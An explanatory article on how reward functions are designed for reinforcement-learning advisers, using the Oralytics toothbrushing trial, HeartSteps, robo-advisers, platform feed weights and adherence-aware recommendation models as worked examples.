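# Reinforcement-learning advisers in regulated settings: reward design, regret and flawed proxies

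## What a reinforcement-learning adviser is

A reinforcement-learning adviser is a computer program that gives people advice, receives a numerical score after each piece of advice, and adjusts its later advice to raise that score. Its designers supply a set of possible actions and a way of scoring the results, but no list of right answers. The program learns by trial and error which actions score well in which circumstances, and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this kind of learning. The advice might be a reminder to take a tablet, a suggested change to a portfolio, or the next video in a feed.

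Those examples come from medicine, investment advice and large online platforms. All three are regulated settings, meaning that public authorities set rules for whoever runs the service. The duties differ because a clinician has a patient, an investment adviser has a client, and a platform has millions of users whom its staff never meet. A score that would pass in one field might not pass in another. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy white paper from UC Berkeley, argues that specifying the score "often amounts to a decision of public policy". It says the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning arise earlier, when someone defines the task.

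### An app that prompts people to brush their teeth

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. It comes with an electric toothbrush whose sensors record how the owner brushes. Before the person's usual morning and evening brushing, an algorithm either sends a prompt or sends nothing. The planned prompts offered a chance to win a gift for oneself or for a charity, commented on past brushing, or gave dental information. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the algorithm's design, and *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it ran. The trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each took part for 70 days, so the algorithm made 140 decisions per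 person.

The *state* is the information the algorithm has when it makes a decision. In the trial, this was the time of day, the person's brushing over the past week, the share of occasions in that week on which a prompt went out, and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The designers wanted to use the morning's brushing for the evening decision, but the toothbrush data reached them only when the user opened the app, and they did not expect most users to do that in time.

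The *action* is whether to send a prompt. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), which reuses the trial's data, notes that the prompt times stayed fixed throughout, so the adviser did not choose them. The *reward* is the number the adviser receives afterwards, in this case a measure of the brushing that followed, less a deduction for too much prompting.

The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. If the actions are pieces of advice, the policy is an advisory policy. The rule can be probabilistic. For example, the Oralytics algorithm estimates how much a prompt adds to the reward in a given state and how uncertain that estimate is. It then sends the prompt with a probability that rises with the chance that the prompt helps. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling.

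After the trial, Trella and colleagues checked whether what the algorithm appeared to have learned could be due to chance. They fitted a simulator to the trial's data, removed the effect of prompts in one chosen state, re-ran the algorithm 500 times, and compared those runs with what had happened in the trial. They found evidence that the algorithm had learned to prompt people in the evening if they had lately averaged about 28 seconds of brushing, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They also found evidence that it had learned not to prompt people in the morning if they averaged about 100 seconds and had been using the app. In another state, the algorithm seemed to have learned that prompts work, but the pattern looked like chance. These checks did not test whether the app improved people's brushing overall, which the team left to the trial's primary analysis.

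### Bandits and Markov decision processes

A prompt can get someone to brush their teeth tonight but also make them a little quicker to dismiss tomorrow's prompt. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) can model both effects. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

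That assumption may not hold for people. Irritation with an app may build up over a month, and a state that covers only the past week won't capture it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical problems in this area, notes that a designer can always restore the assumption by treating the whole history as the state, though that state may be too large to use.

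The aim in an MDP is a high *return*, which is the expected total of all rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}R_t\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ is the reward after decision number $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen under that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the app makes two decisions a day, the reward from the next decision counts for 90% of its full value, and a reward one week away counts for about 23%. Gazi and colleagues also describe discounting as a process that continues with probability $\gamma$ after each step and otherwise stops. Such a process lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which in this example is ten decisions, or five days.

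If $\gamma$ is zero, only the first reward counts, and the problem becomes a *contextual bandit*. The learner sees a context (another word for the state), picks one action and receives one reward, and the action is assumed not to affect the next context. This fits an experiment in which every decision concerns a new patient reasonably well. For an app that prompts the same person 140 times, it is a simplification, which the Oralytics team knew when they chose it.

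Trella and colleagues chose a bandit partly because they had little data. An algorithm for the full MDP has to estimate how each prompt changes the person's next state, and they had only 140 noisy observations per person and a few state features, some of them unreliable. Errors in those estimates would carry over into the estimates of delayed effects, and the algorithm might learn very little before the study ended. A bandit needs only the average reward for each state and action. Leaving out delayed effects introduces a known bias, but the estimates vary less. They also wanted an algorithm that would run unattended for months, because rewriting it halfway through a registered trial would put the trial's validity at risk.

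Because data were scarce, the team also fit one model for all participants instead of one for each. In 500 simulated repeats of the trial, Trella and colleagues found that the shared model gave an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, against 69.4 for separate models. The gap is larger than simulation error, but it is only 0.3 seconds and depends on how accurately the simulator models differences between people.

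A designer can change the reward to account for some of what the bandit leaves out. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty that stands in for the delayed harm of over-prompting. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) also treats the reward as a design choice through which a bandit can approximate full reinforcement learning.

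### Learning online and learning from records

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *online* algorithms, which keep learning while people use them, from *offline* algorithms, which learn from historical data and then stay fixed. Oralytics learned online, with an update every Sunday morning from all participants' data so far. HeartSteps and MiWaves, two related apps described in the paper, also learned online. HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity, and MiWaves decides twice a day whether to send a prompt to young adults who want help cutting down on cannabis.

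Learning from records is safer for the people involved, but records show only the consequences of actions that were taken. The Oralytics team's earlier study, ROBAS 2, tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days without sending any messages, so its data couldn't show how prompts affect brushing. Trella and colleagues therefore asked experts in oral and behavioural health for plausible effect sizes and used those to build their simulations. Offline methods have to be cautious about actions that the old policy rarely took. According to Gazi and colleagues, they usually either use pessimistic estimates for such actions or keep the new policy close to the old one.

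An adviser that learns online makes up for the gap in the records by *exploration*, which means occasionally giving advice that currently looks second-best to find out how well it works. In a game this does no harm. Gazi and colleagues mention an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation. No simulator of comparable quality exists for people, and someone who gets badly timed prompts may delete the app.

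Exploration also helps later research, because analysts can use the records to estimate how a different policy would have performed, which is called off-policy evaluation. The 2022 design kept the probability of a prompt between 0.35 and 0.75 in every state so that both actions would occur in all kinds of circumstances. This makes the trial *micro-randomised*, meaning that the action is randomised at every decision point and not just once at enrolment.

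### The person decides

The textbook MDP describes a controller, a program that picks an action and carries it out. An adviser picks a recommendation, and a person then responds to it. Oralytics, for example, controls a notification on a phone, but not whether the user brushes their teeth. Because the result depends on both the advice and the person's response, the same advisory policy can be good for one group of people and useless for another.

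People often overrule advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by nearly 6%. Overruling can also help. Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, gives an example in which the right choice between two treatments depends on a fact that the clinician can see and the program cannot. Each treatment is equally likely to be the right one, so if the program assigns the treatment itself, the average reward is 1/2. If it recommends that the clinician use her own judgement, the average reward is 1. Della Penna built the example to show that advice can beat control, so it is not evidence of how often that happens.

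The designer then has to decide whether the program should learn the effect of recommending a treatment or the effect of the treatment itself. Scoring each recommendation by whatever follows, including refusal, suits a service that will only ever advise. Learning the effect of the treatment matters if somebody may later apply it directly, but this is harder because people who take a treatment can differ from those who refuse it. Their choices may also carry information. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) gives the example of patients who are more likely to take a treatment when it would benefit them, because they have information that the program lacks.

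### True reward, proxy reward and regret

So far "reward" has meant the number the algorithm receives. The *true reward*, or welfare, is what the adviser is meant to raise for the user, and it can often be measured only late, in part or not at all. The *proxy reward* is the measurable number the algorithm maximises in its place. For a toothbrushing app, the true reward is presumably healthy teeth in ten years, which a ten-week trial cannot measure. Trella and colleagues call brushing quality their "true target" and the penalised number a "surrogate reward", so the penalised number is a proxy for brushing quality, which is itself a proxy for healthy teeth. Evidence that a policy improves brushing therefore does not establish that it reduces cavities.

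The gap between what the reward measures and what users want can be wider on a platform. A video service can log watch time to the second, but it cannot measure as precisely whether that time was well spent. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Twitter, whose users presumably do not use it to maximise their time on the site.

Judging how well an adviser performs requires a comparison. A natural choice is the *baseline policy*, meaning current practice, which in medicine is the standard of care. For Oralytics, the baseline could be sending no prompts. People in ROBAS 2 received no messages and skipped about 40% of their brushing sessions.

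Theorists mostly use a different comparison. *Regret* is the total reward lost, over $T$ decisions, against the best policy in a stated comparison class:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}G_T(\pi)-G_T(\mathcal{L}),\qquad G_T(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_t]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the comparison class, $\mathcal{L}$ is the learning algorithm, and $G_T$ is the total reward that a policy or an algorithm earns on average over $T$ decisions. The formula doesn't specify whether $R_t$ is the true reward or a proxy, and that choice can change which of two advisers looks better. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) shows that when people can refuse what the program assigns, as they can with advice, regret can be defined in several ways, depending on whether the comparison is with the best assignment or the best treatment. These definitions are guaranteed to agree only when everyone complies.

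Nobody can measure regret in a live deployment, because the calculation needs the value of the best policy, which is unknown. Statements about regret therefore come from proofs and simulations, including theorems that bound how fast it grows with $T$. Gazi and colleagues warn that algorithms with good regret bounds can still perform very poorly early on, when there is little data, and an adviser in that phase may well do worse than the baseline. For a person who will receive 140 decisions in all, a good part of them could fall in that phase.

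## How the reward for advice is designed

Two short formulas define the reward for Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, and its designers have published their reasons for most of the numbers in them. A reader can therefore work through the reward by hand and see which actions earn the algorithm a higher reward.

### What counts as good brushing

In their paper on reward design, Trella and colleagues start from the quantity they want to raise, which they call brushing quality. For each decision it is

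$$Q=\min(B-P,\;180)$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds the person brushed and $P$ is the number of seconds they pressed too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them scores 120. Someone who skips the session scores zero.

The score is capped at 180 to keep the algorithm from pushing people to over-brush. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, so brushing for up to a minute beyond that still earns a higher score.

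$Q$ also leaves out where people brush. The team considered measuring how evenly users cover the four quarters of the mouth, but the toothbrush can record this only when it has a Bluetooth connection and the user is standing close to the dock. In the pilot study, the measurement was available for about 82% of sessions, which the team judged too unreliable. As a result, a user who brushes only the front teeth for two minutes scores as well as one who spends that time on the whole mouth.

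### The charge for prompting

The algorithm doesn't learn from $Q$ directly. It learns from $R=Q-C$, where $C$ is a charge for sending a prompt:

$$C=\begin{cases}\xi_1\,\mathbb{I}[\bar B>111]\;\mathbb{I}[\bar A>0.5]+\xi_2\,\mathbb{I}[\bar A>0.8] & \text{if a prompt goes out}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

Each $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\bar B$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past 14 decisions (one week), and $\bar A$ is the share of those decisions that led to a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decisions, so the oldest of the 14 counts about 38% as much as the newest.

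The first part of the penalty applies to people who already brush well and have received prompts more than about half the time. The second applies to anyone who has received prompts more than about 80% of the time. The threshold for brushing well, 111 seconds, is the median session length in the earlier ROBAS 2 study, with sessions longer than 120 seconds counted as 120. Experts chose the other two thresholds because they believed good brushers lose patience with messages sooner. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the same formula for the trial itself.

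Trella and colleagues planned to use $\xi_1=\xi_2=100$. Here is what these values imply for two invented users, Ana and Ben, who have both just received a prompt.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Recent average quality, $\bar B$ | 118 | 45 |
| Quality this time, $Q$ | 120 | 60 |
| Reward $R$ if recent prompt share is 0.6 | 120 − 100 = 20 | 60 − 0 = 60 |
| Reward $R$ if recent prompt share is 0.85 | 120 − 200 = −80 | 60 − 100 = −40 |

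With a prompt share of 0.6, Ana brushed twice as well as Ben, but the algorithm's reward for her was a third of its reward for him. The algorithm's choice depends on the difference in reward between prompting Ana and leaving her alone, so her lower reward is not a grade for her brushing. If it had sent no prompt and she had brushed at her usual 118, the reward would have been 118 instead of 20.

The penalty is so large that a prompt to Ana would have to add more than 100 seconds to her brushing on average to be worth sending. No prompt can do that, because she already averages 118 seconds and $Q$ is capped at 180. For someone like her, the penalty is close to a rule against prompting. Its effect is weaker in practice because the algorithm fits one linear model to everyone's data and always keeps some chance of prompting.

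### Why a bandit needs the charge

A contextual bandit ignores what today's prompt does to tomorrow's brushing. In state $s$, the best rule for a learner that models the full Markov decision process is to send a prompt only if

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid s,\text{prompt}]-\mathbb{E}[Q\mid s,\text{none}]>\eta(s)$$

$$\eta(s)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(S')\mid s,\text{none}]-\mathbb{E}[V^*(S')\mid s,\text{prompt}]\Big)$$

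Here $S'$ is the next state, $V^*(S')$ is the return from there on under the best possible policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. So $\eta(s)$ is the future brushing lost by sending a prompt. If prompts tire people, $\eta(s)$ is positive, and a prompt has to increase brushing now by enough to make up for the later loss.

For a plain bandit, $\eta(s)$ is always zero. But if the bandit's reward is $Q-C$, its best rule is to send a prompt when the immediate gain in $Q$ exceeds $C$. $C$ then plays the role that $\eta(s)$ has in the full problem. Trella and colleagues call it a "crude proxy" for the delayed effect. The algorithm doesn't estimate that effect, because people have chosen a value for it in advance.

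The team judges the algorithm by total brushing quality, $Q$, but has it maximise $R$ because they expect a learner this simple to collect more $Q$ that way than by maximising $Q$ directly. $R$ is an unusual proxy because designers usually use one when what matters is hard to measure, and brushing quality is easy to measure, at least as the team defines it.

$C$ is never negative, so the formula allows for the possibility that prompts do harm later, but not that they do good. If a month of prompts built a habit that outlasted them, the true $\eta(s)$ would be below zero, and the charge would discourage prompts when it should encourage them.

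### Tuning the charge on simulated people

To choose $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the team built a simulator from ROBAS 3, a study of 13 people whose toothbrushes recorded pressure as well as time. For each participant, they fitted a model of whether the person brushed and, if so, how well. Nobody in ROBAS 3 had received messages, so the team had to invent the effect of a message. They drew a separate effect for each simulated user, roughly as large as the effects of factors such as the time of day.

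They then added fatigue to the simulator. After a simulated user has had too many prompts, the effect of further prompts shrinks to 80%, 50% or 0% of its former size, depending on the simulator version. The simulator checks again a week later. If the prompting has eased off, the user recovers. Otherwise, the effect shrinks further.

Each simulated trial had 72 users, with four joining per week, and the team ran 100 trials for every pair of values. They compared the pairs by average total brushing quality and by the total for the user at the 25th percentile, so that they could detect a reward that worked only for good brushers.

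Setting both penalties to zero ($\xi_1=\xi_2=0$) performed worst in every version and on both measures. Larger penalties worked better when fatigue was stronger. At the 25th percentile the best $\xi_1$ was zero, because poor brushers rarely meet the condition that triggers that penalty. The team chose 100 for both as a compromise and said they would reconsider as more data came in, so the deployed values may differ.

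This result is somewhat circular because the simulated users tire under the same conditions that appear in the formula for $C$, with the same thresholds of 111, 0.5 and 0.8. The simulations therefore show that the charge helps if people tire of prompts in the way the designers expect, but they can't show whether people do tire that way.

### What the trial has shown so far

The trial's results hint at how much the penalty $C$ mattered. Trella and colleagues report that the two quantities it depends on, recent prompting and recent brushing quality, had upper quartiles of 45% and about 100 seconds. If the trial kept the planned thresholds, each quantity was below its penalty threshold at least three quarters of the time. Perhaps the algorithm had learned to avoid the penalty, or perhaps it would rarely have incurred it anyway. The trial can't settle this because every participant's data went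 into an algorithm with the same reward, which leaves nothing to compare against.

The resampling analysis compared the trial with simulated runs in which prompts had no effect. For each of 16 states, the team divided the algorithm's estimate of how much a prompt adds to the reward by the uncertainty of that estimate, and tracked the result across the weekly updates.

The apparent learning looked like chance in the state where it is morning and the person has averaged about 28 seconds, has had prompts 45% of the time and did not open the app the day before. The estimate rose during the trial, as it would if the algorithm were learning that prompts work, but it rose in much the same way in simulated runs without any effect. Anyone who saw only the real trial's plot would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

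The algorithm learned about $R$, not $Q$. Its finding that prompts don't help good brushers in the morning could therefore partly reflect the penalty in $R$. That state (about 100 seconds of brushing, with prompts 45% of the time) is just below the penalty's thresholds, and a linear model spreads a penalty into neighbouring states. The published comparison doesn't separate the penalty's effect from the prompts' effect on brushing.

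*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* reports that participants brushed before the prompt arrived in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day windows that contained both. The prompts went out at times participants had given at enrolment, which didn't match many people's routines. If the reward counted brushing over the same windows, it credited nearly half of these prompts with brushing they could not have influenced. That would make real effects harder to detect.

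The other problem is that the record of which prompts were sent can be wrong. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an early fault in which the server sent some participants blank prompt schedules. The learning algorithm was working correctly, but those participants' phones had no prompts to show. Unless someone catches such a fault, the algorithm pairs a reward with a prompt that nobody saw. Staff noticed that few prompts were scheduled, and the team fixed the fault on the next working day and recorded which decisions it had affected.

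The trial's main question, whether prompts improved brushing, still seems to have no public answer. The team does not appear to have published the primary analysis by October 2026. The reported number of participants also varies, as BiotechHunter's *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 98 people, while the team's papers report 79.

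A second phase is under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of its registry entry, lists 230 participants and a completion date in September 2027. All participants get the toothbrush and the app, and one group also gets the coaching. Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, another copy of the entry, gives the primary outcome as the change over 19 weeks in how well participants keep to the recommended frequency and duration of brushing.

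The second phase will not test the reward described above. According to *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, which is more detailed than the registry entry, the system sends a prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5 and adapts only the timing. A model predicts when the person will next brush, and the system sends the prompt somewhat before that, earlier if the prediction is uncertain. According to the same copy of the registry entry, however, reinforcement learning adjusts the timing, frequency and content of the prompts.

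The measure of success for timing is *coverage*, the share of brushing sessions that start within a set number of hours after the scheduled prompt. Among the first 20 people to finish, coverage within three hours was 58.8% with adaptive times, compared with 48.8% with the times they had provided themselves. These figures are preliminary, and coverage is another proxy, because it counts a prompt as a success even if the person would have brushed an hour later anyway.

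The evidence for rewarding $Q-C$ instead of $Q$ still comes only from simulation. If the second phase goes well, it will be evidence for coaching with well-timed prompts, but it won't settle which reward makes the better adviser.

### HeartSteps and the next half hour

The physical activity app HeartSteps uses as its reward the logarithm of the number of steps a person takes in the 30 minutes after a decision (Liao, Greenewald, Klasnja and colleagues, 2020, *Personalized HeartSteps*). A small constant is added to the count first, because zero has no logarithm. Step counts are very uneven, and without the logarithm a few long walks would dominate the data. The logarithm also means that going from 100 steps to 200 raises the reward about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

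A reward measured only over the half hour after a suggestion to exercise can miss later effects. For example, someone who walks at noon because of a suggestion may skip a walk they had planned for the evening.

Liao and colleagues also wanted to account for fatigue without running a full MDP learner. Their program keeps a running measure of how many messages the person has had recently. They assume that a message affects later rewards only through this measure, which lets the program calculate the future value of sending and of not sending. The program then requires the immediate benefit of a suggestion to exceed the difference between these two values.

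HeartSteps again uses the $\eta(s)$ rule, but it puts the estimated future value into the decision and leaves the reward unchanged. It calculates its threshold from a model of later rewards, whereas the Oralytics designers fix theirs beforehand. Trella and colleagues point out, however, that the HeartSteps term depends only on past messages. The Oralytics term also depends on how well the person has been brushing, so it can treat a good brusher and a poor one differently after the same number of prompts.

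### A robo-adviser that has to learn what the client wants

Both health apps have a reward that their designers wrote down for everyone. In investment advice that is harder to do, because clients reasonably want different things. A *robo-adviser* is a program that recommends or manages a portfolio, and how good a portfolio is depends on the client's *risk aversion*, meaning how much expected return they would give up for a steadier one. A common way to write this is

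$$U=\mu-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the return and $\lambda$ is the client's risk aversion. Take an invented portfolio of shares with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and one of bonds with 3% and 5%. For a client with $\lambda=2$, the shares score 0.0375 and the bonds 0.0275. For a client with $\lambda=6$, the shares score −0.0075 and the bonds 0.0225. The same market data lead to opposite advice, and a program that has $\lambda$ wrong will optimise the wrong reward very competently.

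*Robo-Advising* (Alsabah, Capponi, Ruiz Lacedelli and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that learns a client's risk aversion. In each period, the program can either ask the client to choose a portfolio, which reveals something about her attitude to risk, or invest for her using its current estimate, which may be out of date. The model penalizes asking because making a portfolio decision takes the client's time and attention. The program therefore has to ask often enough to understand her preferences, but not so often that she may as well do the work herself.

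They prove that their algorithm comes close to the performance of an adviser that knew the client's preferences from the start, and that the number of periods it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also show that the program can do better than the client alone, because it can correct for mistakes in her individual choices. These results are about a mathematical model and involve no real clients.

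Learning the reward from a client's choices depends on how those choices relate to her preferences. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many decisions. If she consistently misreads a risk chart, the error is harder to detect because her choices look like those of someone who likes risk. The Oralytics designers avoid this problem by defining good brushing themselves, but the reward then leaves out users' own preferences.

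Some papers on portfolio choice use *regret* to mean a feeling of the investor rather than the learning regret defined earlier. They follow the regret theory that David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. In these papers, a client who earned 4% when another asset would have earned 10% is less satisfied than the 4% alone would make her, so the reward includes a deduction for the 6-point gap. An algorithm that learns such a reward also has learning regret, which is a separate number.

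### A weighted sum of predicted actions

An online platform has to choose among thousands of items for each user. A common approach is to predict how likely the user is to do various things with an item, and to add up the predictions:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,\Pr(\text{user } u \text{ takes action } k \text{ on item } i)$$

The actions might be liking a post, replying to it or reporting it. A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities, and the company's staff usually choose the weights $w_k$. Items with higher scores appear higher in the feed. In a reinforcement-learning system, the same weighted sum can serve as the reward, with the actions users actually took replacing the predictions.

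Suppose the system is ranking two posts for one user, a friend's holiday photo and a political argument. The probabilities and weights here are invented, although Twitter published a real set of weights in 2023.

| | Like | Reply | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Political argument | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

If a like and a reply both have weight 1 and reports don't count, the photo scores 0.11 and the argument 0.09, so the photo comes first. Raising the weight of a reply to 5 gives the photo 0.15 and the argument 0.29, so the argument comes first, as it does whenever a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes. Also giving a report a weight of −50 puts the photo back on top, with 0.10 against 0.09. The user and the predictions are the same in all three cases.

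Like $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ in Oralytics, the weights set how much of one thing is worth how much of another. The Oralytics team had a separate measure, total $Q$, for tuning $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and a platform needs one too. If its staff choose the weights by testing which set makes people spend the most time on the site, then the system's real goal is time on the site, even though the formula doesn't include it.

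### Choices that every reward makes

Designers have to choose which outcome to reward, and the easiest one to record is often use of the product. The registry entry for the Oralytics trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, lists as a secondary outcome whether people open the app or tap the notification before the next decision. In the algorithm, opening the app is part of the state but not part of the reward. If the designers had rewarded it, the program would have learned to send notifications that people tap.

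The *horizon*, or how far ahead the reward looks, depends partly on how fast the algorithm has to learn. A reward based on brushing arrives twice a day, while one based on cavities would arrive rarely, perhaps years later. A penalty or an estimate of future value can extend a short horizon slightly, but only to effects that the designers have thought of.

*Burden* has to be expressed in the same units as the benefit. With the planned values, one excess prompt to someone who already brushes well lowers the reward by as much as 100 fewer seconds of brushing would. Participants did not set that exchange rate, and some would probably think it too high or too low.

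The design may also take into account the interests of people other than the person advised. Trella and colleagues mention a chronic pain programme by Piette and colleagues whose reward includes a penalty for certain actions because they use therapists' time, which was scarce. Researchers' interests can also affect the advice without changing the reward. Oralytics keeps the probability of a prompt within limits, so participants sometimes get a prompt the algorithm predicts will be useless, or miss one it predicts will help.

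Finally, designers must choose how to average rewards across people. The Oralytics algorithm maximises the mean reward over all participants and decisions, so a second of brushing counts the same for everybody up to the cap. Suppose one policy adds 20 seconds for a person who brushes for 100, and another adds 15 seconds for a person who brushes for 28. The first raises the mean more. If the designers had taken logarithms, as in HeartSteps, the first gain would be worth 0.18 and the second 0.43, so the algorithm would favour the second policy, which helps the person who brushes less. On a platform that adds up rewards over all sessions, someone who visits twenty times a day has twenty times the influence of someone who visits once.

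## Advice that people may not follow

Both health apps in the last section learn from whatever follows a prompt, whether or not the person did as it suggested. An adviser that plans several steps ahead also has to predict what the person will do, and most planning methods assume that people always do as advised. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet drop that assumption. In their model, a program recommends a policy $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ to someone who already has habits, which the baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ describes. The *adherence level* $\theta$ is the probability that the person follows the advice, so the policy in effect is a mixture:

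$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

If $\theta$ is 0.7, a clinician follows the program's recommendation 70% of the time and otherwise does what she would have done without it. The model does not include her reasons for following or ignoring a recommendation.

### A first step that needs a second

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a five-state example to show that the best decision can be the wrong one to recommend. The numbers below are theirs, and the clinical story is only an illustration.

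A clinician can prescribe an old drug or a new one. With the old drug, the reward is 0 at the next visit and 1 at every later visit. With the new drug, the reward is 0.1 at the next visit, when the dose needs adjusting. The reward at every later visit is then 1 if she adjusts the dose and −1 if she doesn't. Without advice, she prescribes the old drug, and she would not adjust the dose of the new one. This tendency not to adjust doesn't currently reduce the reward, because none of her patients take the new drug.

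With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, the old drug has a return of 0.50 and the new drug with the adjustment has 0.55. The best decision is therefore to prescribe the new drug and adjust it. If a program recommends both steps and the clinician follows each with probability $\theta$, the return is $0.5+\theta(\theta-0.95)$:

| Adherence level $\theta$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
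|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.550 |

The advice beats current practice only if she follows it more than 95% of the time. Below that, the program should recommend the old drug. (A formula later in the paper puts the switch at 90%, but it seems to have lost a factor of two, since the return at 90% is below the baseline's.)

The threshold rises as future rewards get more weight, and is about 99.95% at a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$. Perfect adherence would then gain 0.099 over the old drug, while a clinician who follows 99% of the advice would lose about 1.84, nearly nineteen times as much.

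Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, there is an MDP in which advice that assumes perfect adherence does worse than the baseline by at least that much. The proof uses this example and lets $\gamma$ approach 1. In this example, the baseline's return also grows without limit, and the loss is never more than half of it, though a penalty harsher than −1 would raise that share. So even rare deviations can cause very large losses, but the theorem doesn't show how many real problems resemble this example.

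### Planning for the adherence level

The correction is fairly simple. For each state $s$ and recommended action $a$, the designer replaces the reward $r$ and the next-state probabilities $P$ with averages:

$$r'(s,a)=\theta\,r(s,a)+(1-\theta)\,r(s,b)$$

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\theta\,P(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\theta)\,P(s'\mid s,b)$$

Here $b$ is what the person does in state $s$ without advice. The averages define an ordinary MDP, so any standard method can find the best advice. As $\theta$ falls from 1 to 0, the best advice changes in jumps from the best decision to the baseline, sometimes with several other policies in between. If a designer knows only a range for $\theta$, they can plan for the lowest value, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove gives the best worst-case performance.

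The benefit of planning for imperfect adherence depends on what people do when they ignore the advice. In a simulated treatment problem with five health states and three doses, assuming perfect adherence reduced the achievable return by up to 6.5% if the doctor's habit was to give the low dose. The loss was at most 1% if the habit was the medium dose, and almost nothing if it was the high dose. In a model of machine maintenance, the loss reached 13%. Both models are small and simplified, so the percentages don't carry over to real clinics or factories.

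In a contextual bandit, where actions don't affect later states, adherence can change which advice is best only if people follow some kinds of advice more readily than others. Suppose an hour's exercise would do someone 10 units of good and a short walk 4, but she would follow the first suggestion 10% of the time and the second 50%. Suggesting the hour's exercise would then do 1 unit of good on average, and suggesting the walk would do 2.

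In the model, people also decide afresh each time whether to follow the advice. Suppose instead that, in the two-drug example with $\gamma=0.5$, half of all clinicians follow every recommendation and the other half follow none. Average adherence is 50%, but nobody starts the new drug and then fails to adjust it. The average return is 0.525, better than the baseline, whereas clinicians who each follow half of the advice at random get 0.275. A designer who measures only average adherence can't tell these cases apart. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet list random but consistent behaviour as a case in which they don't know whether their method gives the best advice.

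In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) estimate the adherence level $\theta$ as the share of past recommendations that the person followed. They update the estimate while the program learns the value of each action by trial and error. The designer must already know the person's habits, and those habits must be perfectly regular. Otherwise the program can't distinguish someone who took the advice from someone who would have done the same thing anyway. In simulations of stock ordering and machine maintenance, the method did only slightly better than the baseline when $\theta$ was below 0.5, and clearly better above that.

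### The option to defer

An adviser can also withhold advice. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) add an action called *defer*, which leaves the person to act out of habit. They also let the adherence level vary with the state and the advice. To limit interruptions, they subtract a penalty $\beta$ from the reward each time the adviser gives advice. Unlike the Oralytics penalty, this one applies however little advice the person has had lately.

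They prove that wherever the best policy under this charge gives advice, giving it and then advising as well as possible earns at least $\beta$ more than giving no advice from then on. Advice may fall short of that margin because the person already does well or is unlikely to follow it. If $\beta$ is hard to choose, one can instead limit the amount of advice, for example to an average of three pieces per session. The charge is then set to keep the program within that limit.

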